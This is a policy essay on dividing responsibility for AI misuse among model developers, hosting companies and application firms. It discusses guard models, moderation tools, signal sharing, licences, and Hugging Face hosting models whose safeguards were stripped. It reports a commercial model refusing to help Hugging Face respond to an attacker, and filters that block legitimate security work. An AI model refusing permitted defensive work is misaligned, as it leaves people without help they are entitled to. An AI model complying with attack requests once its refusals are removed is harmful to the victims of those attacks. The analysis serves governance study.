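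Older classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, so changing their rules requires retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the tenant writes a policy in ordinary language and submits it with the text to check. The model applies the policy and returns a decision with its reasoning. The coding firm could permit questions about weaknesses in a customer's own software and flag requests that name someone else's network. If the policy blocked too much, the firm could rewrite it the same afternoon without retraining the model.

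A tenant can sometimes use an existing policy instead of writing its own. For example, OpenAI has published policies for protecting teenagers, which other organizations can adapt or translate. The discussion platform Discord and the safety company SafetyKit were among the early testers of the guard models.

The guard models can be slow and expensive to run on every message. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes on only the content that needs a closer look, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16 per cent of all computing in some of its recent launches. At the same split, a firm with a monthly model bill of $412 would pay about $78 more for screening, which it could probably afford. The models' decisions are also far from perfect. On a hard test that required the right answer under several policies at once, the larger model scored 46.3 per cent, against 43.2 per cent for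 GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Somebody at the firm would still have to check the alerts and decide how to respond.

The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) provides software for that later work. It began in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. Discord, which gave ROOST one of its main tools, argues in *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* that smaller platforms should not have to rebuild what larger ones already have.

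That tool, Osprey, applies rules to events such as logins, posts and new accounts. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* presents the early 2026 version as ready for everyday use, and any organization can run it free on its own machines. An AI firm could write a rule that flags a new account after ten refused requests in an hour, then use Osprey to look for similar accounts.

The best measurements come from Bluesky, a social network with about 39 million users in September 2025. ROOST (2026) reported that Osprey processed more than 45 million events a day there and triggered over 100,000 enforcement actions, or roughly one for every 450 events. Bluesky's staff wrote 22 rules a month, up from 13 with their previous tools, and expected to save about $70,000 a year on data storage. One rule, about 20 lines long, labels new accounts as spammers if they come from certain countries and link to a known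 spam site.

These results show that Osprey can handle a large volume of events and that analysts can write rules for it without waiting for engineers. ROOST did not report how many of the actions were mistakes or whether abuse on Bluesky fell. Bluesky also had safety analysts and engineers before it adopted Osprey, and they had to connect it to their existing systems. A ten-person AI firm could install the same software but might have no staff to use it.

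A second ROOST tool, Coop, helps people review flagged material and report it. According to Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, organizations of various sizes use Coop, including Bluesky. ROOST also offers it to the "fediverse", a group of small, independently run social networks that can exchange posts. The tools still have gaps. ROOST has heard "repeated pleas" for an openly licensed program that can recognize new images of child sexual abuse, but did not include one in its plans for 2026.

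### Sharing warnings about users

Tenants could also warn one another about people they have banned. If one person misused several services, the tenants might find the same email address or payment account in their records, which could reveal a pattern that the host cannot see.

Lantern already applies this approach in one narrow area, combating the sexual exploitation of children online. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023. A member that finds abuse on its service can share a "signal" with the others, such as a web address, a codeword or information about an account. Each of the others then checks the signal against its own service and decides whether to act. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists 35 participating companies, including OpenAI, Reddit and PayPal.

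By the end of 2025, members had shared 2,047,982 signals, which had contributed to 353,806 enforcement actions. According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, these included action against 102,082 accounts in 2024, not counting anything already done by the company that shared the signal. Some of those accounts might have stayed open if each company had relied only on its own evidence.

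The figures in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* add up to about 244,000 actions on accounts, web addresses and pieces of content in 2024, but only about 77,000 in 2025, even though the number of companies that contributed regularly almost doubled, to 23. Lantern did not necessarily become less useful, because the Tech Coalition had begun to favour smaller, more precise uploads over bulk ones, and most of the fall was in blocked web addresses. But the number of signals is a poor guide to how much abuse members will stop.

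Lantern is free and requires no engineering work, yet a very small tenant would struggle to join. The Tech Coalition requires applicants to confirm that they have enough staff to review signals by hand and investigate cases. Members also sign a legal agreement and complete training and a data-protection assessment every year. One of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 could not meet these requirements and had to leave. These requirements protect people from losing their accounts over a false or careless report, but they also exclude many of the firms that most need help.

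Lantern also covers only child exploitation, partly to protect privacy. If the coding firm banned a customer for trying to write ransomware, it could not use Lantern to warn other tenants. A similar scheme for AI misuse would have to define what counts as a signal, since a request for attack code may be legitimate on another tenant's service.

Tenants without staff could pay a specialist to monitor for misuse. Discord reports that the company Musubi has announced a managed service built on Coop, so its customers would not have to run the software themselves. A specialist with 2,000 AI tenants could offer something close to the $300 arrangement, and each tenant could explain what its users were supposed to be doing. But the specialist would need to read the tenants' flagged conversations, and a malicious tenant would not sign up.

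## The case for making hosts responsible

A specialist that monitors misuse for tenants sees only the tenants that hire it. A host can see every tenant, because all their requests run on its machines, and it can refuse to answer any request.

### The last point of control

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review for policymakers, pointed out that once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can use and change them without the developer's oversight. It also judged that the technical safeguards for open-weight models were still immature. If somebody misuses K3 on Fireworks's machines, Fireworks can still intervene, but Moonshot, which developed the model, no longer can.

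*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that once a model's weights are published, customer checks and usage monitoring move to "distribution platforms and downstream deployers, which are the main remaining levers". The team comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specializes in AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. They note that the developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, restrict prompts and answers, and oversee where customers deploy the model, because it controls the interface between the user and the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

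A distribution platform is a website where people download model weights, such as Hugging Face. It can refuse to offer a model, but it can't see what people do with the model after downloading it. "Downstream deployers" could mean either Fireworks or the small firm, so it is unclear which of them should monitor end users. Tse and colleagues want both hosts and application developers to have internal controls. They leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a released model to do harm. Z.AI would also benefit if duties moved from developers to platforms, although the framework still calls developers' own governance "the foundation".

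Tse and colleagues support their claim about the remaining levers by citing *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute recommended customer checks and noted that halting downloads can slow a dangerous model's spread, even though nobody can recall the existing copies. But it also considered filtering harmful material out of the training data and audits with full access to the model to be among the most important measures, and developers would have to arrange both before release. The institute therefore supports checks by platforms as one measure among several, which is weaker support than the framework's wording suggests.

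Unlike developers, hosts can run a filter that their tenants can't remove. A developer can publish a guard model with its weights, but anyone who runs the weights can switch the guard off. A tenant on Fireworks's shared endpoint never holds the weights, so it could not remove a filter that Fireworks ran in front of the model.

### Lessons from banks and airlines

Governments already require some private companies to check their customers. Banks must verify identities, keep records and act against illicit payments, and airlines must refuse to board certain passengers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposed a similar arrangement for compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power for AI.

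They proposed four roles for these companies. A provider would protect models and data from theft, keep records of how much computing power each customer used, verify customers' identities and some of their activities, and restrict customers that broke the rules. The records would matter most after an incident, because a customer that had broken the law might not have kept its own. Because each provider serves several AI companies, a regulator could also oversee many of them through a few providers.

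Heim and colleagues aimed their proposal at companies that train or run the most advanced models on a very large scale. They wanted to spare smaller customers, such as a firm that spends $412 a month on K3. They also excluded services that sell access to ready-made models, as Fireworks does, but noted that the same four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services.

In some respects the proposal suits Fireworks better than the companies it was meant for. Heim and colleagues judged it "highly feasible" for a compute provider to cut off an account, but thought the provider could not cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Fireworks loaded K3 itself, so it knows which model it is serving and can withdraw it.

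Restrictions can also be milder than closing an account. Heim and colleagues suggest a provider could slow a customer's access or stop a single workload while it investigates. Fireworks, for example, could lower the coding firm's request limit for an hour after a burst of suspicious prompts. A thief with the firm's key would get less done, and most of the firm's customers could keep working.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

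Neither a host nor a tenant bears much of the cost when someone uses a model to commit a crime. If an end user writes ransomware with K3, the victims pay for the damage, while Fireworks and the coding firm both earn money from the request. Without a legal duty or a threat to their reputation, both companies have a reason to spend too little on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor invoked the least-cost avoider principle in arguing for monitoring by hosts. The principle offers a way to choose whether the host or the tenant should have a duty to do more.

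Suppose a monitoring system costs F a year to set up and staff, however many tenants it covers. Handling one tenant's alerts costs another h a year if the host does it, or t if the tenant does. For N tenants, host monitoring costs F + Nh, while monitoring by each tenant separately costs N(F + t). Host monitoring is cheaper when h − t is less than F(N − 1)/N, which is close to F when there are many tenants.

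If F is $20,000 and the host has 2,000 tenants, monitoring by the host is cheaper unless handling each tenant's alerts costs the host about $20,000 a year more than it would cost the tenant. A gap that large is unlikely for a small firm with a few alerts a month. A large tenant with its own safety team has already paid F, so only h and t matter. Such a tenant will often be cheaper than the host because it knows its users and can resolve an alert more quickly.

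Any comparison of hosts and tenants should also include the harm done by mistakes. A host may be able to detect an honest tenant's malicious end user more easily than the tenant can, but its response will often do more harm than the tenant's would, because suspending the tenant also cuts off innocent customers.

When a tenant is malicious, assigning the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most easily would put it on the tenant, which could simply stop but won't. The duty has to fall on a company likely to obey it, and the host is the obvious choice. The host is also well placed to deal with a stolen API key.

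In some cases a duty on hosts would add little, because someone outside the chain can prevent the harm most easily, as email providers do when they scan for phishing. The argument is also weak for a supplier of bare machines, because it would have to inspect its customers' software before it could see any prompts.

### Modified models on Hugging Face

Distribution platforms could prevent some misuse with little effort by refusing to offer models that people have modified to comply with harmful requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the news site Transformer, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November. The number has grown quickly. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported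 over 6,000 models with one common type of modification, up from about 600 in 2024.

Hugging Face carries more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), so about one in 460 had such a label. A simple search would find these models because their uploaders had labelled them, whereas nobody could examine all 3 million by hand. The count is only a rough guide to the danger, since a label doesn't prove that a model is very capable and several entries may be versions of the same model.

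Some of the underlying models can write working cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker cites September tests in which Anthropic found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, a version of the model without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

Hugging Face's rules do not clearly cover these models. The company prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A model trained to write ransomware would break this rule, but a general model that no longer refuses anything might not, because its maker may have had no particular use in mind. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine".

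In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another modified GLM-5.3, which people could download after accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Models that other uploaders promoted for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left the others. The rule against hacking content would seem to cover any model advertised for attacks in its own description, so the problem in those cases is the rule's enforcement more than its wording.

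Hugging Face has explained its approach more fully for images of people. *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasizes consent, including people's consent to how others represent them. Moderators can use consent to judge a model that imitates a real actress, but it helps little with a coding model because the possible victims of a future attack are unknown.

Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven, even where consent was plainly missing. In July 2025, it removed some but not all of the deepfake models that journalists had reported to it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Its executives had written elsewhere that responsibility for such material "lies with society as a whole". A year later, the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the platform, and seven produced fake nude images even though the testers didn't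 try to bypass any safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

Hugging Face relies partly on its users to find problems. Anyone can report a model, which opens a public discussion on its page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide. This lets outsiders see the complaint, but it may also alert the uploader and attract people who want the model.

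### Whether misuse moves elsewhere

The main objection to making hosts responsible is that abusers will move from a strict host to a laxer one. This has already happened among distribution platforms. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

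The move shows that a ban on one platform did not remove the models from circulation, but a count of uploads doesn't measure how many people followed them. Someone who had been browsing Civitai might not have known where to look next, so the total number of abusive images could have fallen even though most of the models remained available.

Web hosting provides an older example. In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian web host whose customers included the operators of several large spam networks. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight. It returned to its earlier volume within about four months, by Google's count, after the spammers moved to other hosts. Disconnecting a single company brought a real but temporary benefit.

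Somebody who misuses a hosted AI model may be able to move more easily than the spammers could. The spammers had to regain control of thousands of infected computers, whereas a tenant of Fireworks can switch hosts by changing the address, the key and perhaps the model's name in its software. A rule that covered only some hosts would therefore have a limited effect. Heim and colleagues faced the same difficulty with compute providers, and concluded that many countries would need to adopt their scheme.

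The largest models are expensive to run, which makes moving to a private machine much harder. Few abusers could buy the hardware for K3, which needs at least eight top-end chips just to load. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. They also warn that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. Those users could download a modified model of K3's size but would still need somewhere to run it.

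But they could rent a machine. If eight suitable chips cost $5 an hour each, ten hours would cost $400, about what the coding firm spends on K3 in a month. They would also need the skill to set the model up, and might have to give the supplier a name and payment details. This is enough trouble to deter a casual fraudster, but not a criminal group that expects to make thousands of dollars from one attack.

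Some criminals already make this effort. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an analysis of 212 real cases that identified eight language models behind malicious services. Some of those services used models without safeguards. Criminals who move from Fireworks to rented machines also become harder to observe, because the company renting out the machines would not ordinarily see their prompts. For that company, the identity checks and usage records that Heim and colleagues propose would be more useful than a content filter.

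Smaller models weaken the cost barrier further, because they can run on a good desktop computer without a host. An abuser who switches to one loses some capability, but perhaps not for long. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute also found that open-weight models were much cheaper to run.

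Displacement therefore reduces the value of a duty on hosts but does not eliminate it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that freely available modified models attract criminals. Stokel-Walker adds that a determined criminal could modify a model without help, but that this is different from offering modified models to everybody. Similarly, a strict host can stop people who would not bother to move to another host, and delay some of those who would.

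### Blocking legitimate work

A host that is punished for missing abuse but not for refusing honest customers will refuse too much. This especially affects security work, since defenders and attackers often need the same code. In July 2026, while responding to an attacker, Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2 after a commercial model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). If every host of open-weight models had used the same filter as the commercial provider, Hugging Face might have had to run the model on its own machines.

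Experts disagree about how much such uses matter. Woodward told Stokel-Walker that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits were too small to justify the risk, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how models represent refusal, wanted researchers to look for ways to customize models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

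Hosts could follow Z.AI, which gave vetted security companies access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Fireworks could have a strict filter by default and a looser one for tenants that prove they do security work. The vetting would cost money, and a small consultancy might find it harder to pass than a large one. But it would cost less than reviewing each request and would give the host some of the context it normally lacks.

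Hosts can also make arbitrary political choices. Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A company co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the terms of the underlying software. A vaguely worded legal duty would give hosts more occasions for such decisions. Published criteria and a right of appeal would at least make them easier to challenge. Hugging Face does accept complaints about its moderation decisions by email, according to ConductAtlas.

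### Privacy and the position of small hosts

A duty to detect misuse could require hosts to read a lot of confidential text. Heim and colleagues' scheme largely avoided this problem because it used billing and usage records from a few large companies. A duty on Fireworks would cover the source code and business plans of customers of thousands of small firms.

The zero-retention defaults at Together AI and Fireworks ease privacy worries and still allow live filtering. A host could also store only what a classifier flags, as AWS does with OpenAI's closed models, though it would first have to change its promise to customers. The remaining loss of privacy would mainly affect people whose requests look suspicious, including the security researchers whom filters already inconvenience most.

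New duties would also favour large hosts. The monitoring team of four described earlier would cost $600,000 a year, which is 0.6 per cent of revenue for a host that takes in $100 million but 20 per cent for one that takes in $3 million. The smaller host would have to raise its prices, monitor less thoroughly or leave the market. Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition, but only because it applied to companies with very large computing facilities.

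The market is already consolidating. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require users to have Nvidia hardware. If small platforms could not afford to meet a new duty, more of their users would move to Hugging Face and depend on that promise.

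A government could exempt hosts below a certain revenue, but abusers could then seek out the exempt hosts. It could instead require every host to verify its tenants and respond to reports, and require continuous monitoring only from hosts that serve the most capable models. A company that can afford the machines to serve K3 commercially can probably afford some monitoring. Smaller hosts could use the free guard models and review software available to tenants, and one installation would cover all their customers.

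## The case for making developers responsible

An abuser who leaves a strict host can often find the same model at a laxer one, because the hosts download the same weights. Moonshot is the only company in the K3 example that could change those weights before anyone else had a copy. If it had kept a dangerous ability out of K3 during training, every host and tenant would have benefited, including those that never check for misuse. A developer can also test a new model once and share the results, so that seven hosts don't each repeat much of the same work.

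### Why NIST starts with developers

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, makes a similar argument. These voluntary draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cover the deliberate use of powerful models to harm the public. They are mainly for "initial developers", who know the most about a model's design, training and basic abilities. These developers can reduce risks early, before the model goes into many applications, and they decide how others first get access to it. NIST accepts that developers may share responsibility with others, and gives hosts and application developers smaller roles.

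If K3's training data included a large collection of working cyberattacks, Moonshot would be in a position to know, but Fireworks might find out only through its own tests or after an incident.

AI 800-1 may never have become final. NIST took comments on this second draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A year later, NIST's web page *Guidelines* (2024) still listed it as a draft, though NIST had not updated the page since January 2025. NIST's AI centre has since changed its name and turned to other subjects. In October 2026, the centre and two US security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is about AI agents that act without instructions, not people who misuse models. AI 800-1 is therefore better evidence of NIST's reasoning in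 early 2025 than of current US policy.

### Testing and staged release

A company that keeps its weights private can test its model with the filters and refusals in place, but an open-weight developer also has to consider what the model could do after other people modify it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models before release, by training them on harmful examples or editing their weights, and then measure what the altered versions can do. Sending prompts and reading the answers, as ordinary tests do, shows only the minimum that a determined attacker could achieve.

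Moonshot could train a copy of K3 to comply with requests for attack code and then repeat the hacking tests. It could also compare the results with those of existing models, since a release adds little risk if it only matches what people can already get cheaply. NIST recommends that developers consider changing or delaying a release if the remaining risk is too high. Tse and colleagues would set a lower risk limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't restrict access later.

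Developers may have a commercial reason to judge their own models leniently, and governments are only beginning to check their work. The US has a voluntary safety review for new models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). China is moving towards a security review for its most advanced open-weight models and may confine the most sensitive ones to domestic use (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

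A developer can also release a model in stages. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through its own interface. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped write, the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

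The delay gave defenders only a brief head start. By early October, people were distributing versions of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed on Hugging Face. Moonshot had even less time to learn from public use of K3, because it released the weights the same month it announced the model.

A developer could let selected hosts serve the model before anyone can download it. The developer would have a contract with every host during that period and could withdraw the model if something went wrong. Small tenants would lose little, because most rent access anyway. Hosts that the developer did not select would lose more, as would researchers who need the weights.

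### Documentation and guard models

Microsoft leaves tenants to decide whether K3 suits their purpose, so the coding firm depends heavily on what Moonshot publishes about the model. NIST recommends that developers publish their test methods and results, describe their safeguards and explain what companies building on the model should do to prevent misuse. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models similarly encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring is so difficult after release.

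Such documentation could help Fireworks set its filters by showing which kinds of harmful request K3 usually refuses, which it often answers, and whether it refuses as reliably in other languages. A detailed public list of weaknesses would also help attackers, so Moonshot could publish a summary and send the full results to hosts privately.

The developer can also release a guard model with the weights. Users who run the weights themselves can switch it off, but Tse and colleagues still expect it to prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled abusers and give other companies a starting point for their own safeguards. Moonshot could train a guard for K3 on the harmful requests that K3 answered during testing. An outside supplier would have to find those requests itself.

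### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Developers can also forbid harmful uses in their licences, but Moonshot hardly does so. The K3 licence requires users to obey the law but lists no other forbidden uses. For the earlier Kimi K2, Moonshot AI (2025) took a standard open-source licence and added only the condition that very successful products display the model's name. K3's licence added the separate agreement for large hosts, so Moonshot has tightened its commercial terms without adding rules on misuse.

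Other developers have written much longer lists. In April 2024, Kevin Klyman of Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, examined the acceptable use policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models, and counted 127 different restrictions. The open-weight developers forbade 24.5 uses on average and the closed ones 20. This may be because a long list adds little burden for an open-weight developer that can't enforce it against individual users. Many open-weight developers also used the same standard licences, which had long lists, while others had no policy and were left out of the average.

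Hosts would have found developers' policies hard to enforce. AWS sold models from several developers with quite different rules, so it would have needed separate checks for each or one very strict policy for all of them. Klyman found little evidence that hosts were filtering prompts to enforce developers' rules.

Many popular models now have no such rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 top models. Of these, 61 per cent had permissive open-source licences, which allow almost any use, and about 21 per cent had an acceptable use policy, either in the licence or in a separate document.

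LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese models, has a deliberately permissive licence. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its licence, so restrictions can burden responsible users without stopping malicious ones. This is convincing for a fraud ring but less so for Fireworks, which has a business to protect and lawyers to review licences. Klyman expected most companies to comply for that reason, even if the developer never enforced its policy.

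Some developers combine a permissive licence with a separate acceptable use policy. People must accept such a policy before downloading Apertus 1.5 from Hugging Face, and the site records their acceptance, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The record could later show that a host knew the rules. However, the host's tenants never download the weights, so they would be bound only if the host put the same rules in its own terms.

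A developer that sued over misuse would face uncertain law, because its licence depends on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. The abuser may also have got the model from somebody else, who had no duty to enforce the original terms. As of December 2024, AI companies had not tried to enforce their restrictions on use, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). A developer may have acted against a host or tenant since then, but for the first few years of these licences hosts had little reason to expect enforcement.

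### Restrictions that disappear from copies

People constantly make new models from old ones by fine-tuning them, merging several or compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. The new model automatically inherits many of its parent's abilities, but its maker has to copy any restrictions on use to the new model's page.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often those restrictions remain visible. They collected details of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They then used a program to search the licence texts for restrictions on harmful use. In a test on 200 licences, 96 per cent of the licences it flagged had such restrictions, and it found 91 per cent of the licences that had them.

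The team traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions through as many as ten generations. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by about 41 per cent with each generation, which is a half-life of 1.31 generations.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could determine a model's status from public information. An outsider could not do so if the model had no recognizable licence, or if its ancestors' licences were missing or conflicting. One generation from the original, an outsider could determine the status of only 38 per cent of models. The figure was sometimes above 50 per cent in the next three generations, but fell to 26 per cent in the sixth and 9 per cent in the seventh.

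The team chose a threshold of 20 per cent and called seven generations the "governance horizon" because the share falls below that threshold there. The term makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since 62 per cent of models already failed in the first generation.

Licence terms are preserved somewhat better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues gave Python packages under a strict open-source licence a restrictiveness score of 1. The average score of the packages that depended on them fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, which makes their terms easier to trace. The comparison is rough because the two scores measure different things.

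Hugging Face could preserve more of this information. In simulations, a rule that passed restrictions from parent to child did not move the horizon if Hugging Face enforced it on fewer than half of the models with missing information. Many families of models had no clear licence anywhere, so there was nothing to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive default for those families, worked better. With 75 per cent enforcement, the horizon moved to about 20 generations on average. A declaration would make the rules visible, but people could still ignore them.

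The study covers one platform at one time, and a restriction may still apply legally after it disappears from a model's page. The K3 example largely avoids the problem because Fireworks serves Moonshot's own release. If the coding firm instead built its assistant on a stranger's modified model and uploaded those weights to Foundry, the firm and its host might be unable to tell which restrictions applied.

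### After the weights are public

The main objection to relying on developers is that they lose most of their control when they release a model. Moonshot cannot see misuse on Fireworks or recall the weights. If it finds a serious flaw in K3, it can publish a corrected version, but each host decides whether to install it, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct it for every customer at once.

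Moonshot also has no contract with the coding firm, and it needs none with a host whose revenue is below the licence's threshold. Better testing before release would not make up for this, because much misuse involves requests that look innocent, such as those for the phishing emails that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Developers can still learn something about misuse indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest that they study abuse of comparable closed services, watch the modified models that people publish and exchange warnings with other companies. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi models itself, which gives it another source. If one of its customers finds a prompt that gets K3 to write ransomware, the same prompt will probably work on Fireworks. But Moonshot would not learn about an attack that depended on the coding firm's own instructions or tools.

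Moonshot has more influence over large hosts than the objection suggests. The $20 million threshold is so low that almost every cloud platform that resells models must sign an agreement to offer K3, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. Moonshot has been seeking as much as 30 per cent of revenue in some of these agreements, according to a Reuters report cited by the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. It could use the same negotiations to ask hosts to run a guard model and report serious misuse. If Moonshot takes a share of a host's revenue, it would also struggle to argue that misuse on that host's service is not its concern.

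Such conditions could also be passed on to tenants. Databricks, a data and AI company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them to build competing models. Moonshot's public licence for K3 contains no such ban, so the rule may come from a private agreement between the companies. Databricks can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. Its special terms for Kimi contain no rules against fraud or malware, so any would have to be in its general agreement with customers. But a developer could use the same kind of arrangement to pass on rules about misuse to a host's customers.

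Hosts might resist by offering a rival model with a permissive licence instead, and a developer that asked for too much would lose business. The doubts about copyright also weaken Moonshot's position against a host that refuses to sign, though few large companies would want to test the question in court.

Moonshot can also warn hosts it has no contract with. Commercial hosts are easy to find because they advertise. Willison (2026) noted that on the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. A few emails could therefore reach companies that serve many tenants. Moonshot could describe a new jailbreak, supply an updated guard model or ask the hosts to replace the weights. A host that ignored the warning could not easily claim later that it had not known about the flaw.

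NIST recommends that developers also ask the companies distributing a model to monitor it for misuse and share what they learn. Fireworks could tell Moonshot about attacks it notices, but since it stores no prompts by default, it would often have no examples to send.

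## The case for dividing the work by layer, as cloud computing does

Moonshot can retrain K3, Fireworks can filter every request to its copy, and the coding firm can ask a customer to explain a suspicious request. No one company can do all three. Cloud companies faced a similar problem when customers began to keep data on machines they didn't own. They responded by publishing shared responsibility models, tables that assign some security duties to the provider and others to the customer. Several organizations have since written versions for AI.

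### How cloud companies divide security

A customer's share of the work depends on how much of the system it controls. AWS expects customers who rent its EC2 machines to maintain and patch the operating system, manage their own software and configure the firewall. For managed services such as S3, which stores files, AWS runs the operating system and the platform. Customers still have to manage their data, choose encryption options and decide who gets access.

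Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* uses a database to explain the difference. A company that installs a database on a rented machine has to patch and update it. If the company uses a managed database instead, the cloud provider does that maintenance. Either way, the company is responsible for the data it puts in.

Customers have the least to do when they use finished software, such as web-based email. Even so, Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* lists data, accounts, access, and the devices that connect to the service as every customer's responsibility.

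Organizations can use K3 at each of these levels. An organization that rents eight chips from Vast.ai and installs K3 itself has to supply its own filters and monitoring, while one that calls K3 on Fireworks uses a managed platform. For the businesses that buy the coding assistant, K3 is part of a finished product. The coding firm is therefore a customer of Microsoft and Fireworks and a provider to its own users, and it has duties in both roles.

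Dividing the work by layer appeals to small firms mainly because the provider does the routine work. Microsoft argues that organizations with their own data centres often lack the staff for all their security duties, and that attackers exploit the ones they neglect. Moving to the cloud passes much of this work to the provider. Microsoft profits from such moves, but the argument is plausible, and it also applies to monitoring for misuse.

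### When the customer is the attacker

Cloud companies designed these tables to protect customers from outsiders. A customer that leaves its database open to the internet will probably suffer for it, so it has a reason to do its share. The victim of AI misuse is usually a third party, so a careless tenant may lose nothing. A malicious tenant wants the monitoring to fail.

Cloud companies have always had some criminal customers, such as spammers, but they deal with them mostly through acceptable use policies and abuse teams. The security tables were not meant for this, so an AI version that covers misuse needs a backup for every duty it gives to the tenant.

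### Early versions for AI

Microsoft divides an AI service into three layers, on the general principle that whoever performs a task is responsible for its security. The platform layer runs the model and needs a safety system that filters harmful prompts and outputs. At the application layer, the company that builds the product inspects the material it adds to each prompt and checks any connections to other software. At the usage layer, organizations write rules for acceptable use and train their staff.

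It is unclear how much of this applies to K3. Microsoft's general cloud guidance accepts responsibility for "model hosting, and platform-level safeguards", but Fireworks hosts K3 on its own machines. In its guide to Fireworks models, Microsoft makes "no representations regarding the behavior, performance, or risk profile" of them. The default guardrail is the only platform safeguard Microsoft clearly supplies for K3.

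Manral (2023) proposed a division of responsibilities in *Generative AI*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure cloud computing. On a managed platform, the provider would secure the model and the data used to train it. The provider could also supply "some" control over prompts, and the customer would handle the rest. Manral's main examples were services such as Azure OpenAI, whose operators could deal directly with the model's developer. Fireworks can secure its copy of K3 but can't take responsibility for training data it has never seen. Because "some" is undefined, Fireworks and the coding firm could also each assume that the other is filtering prompts.

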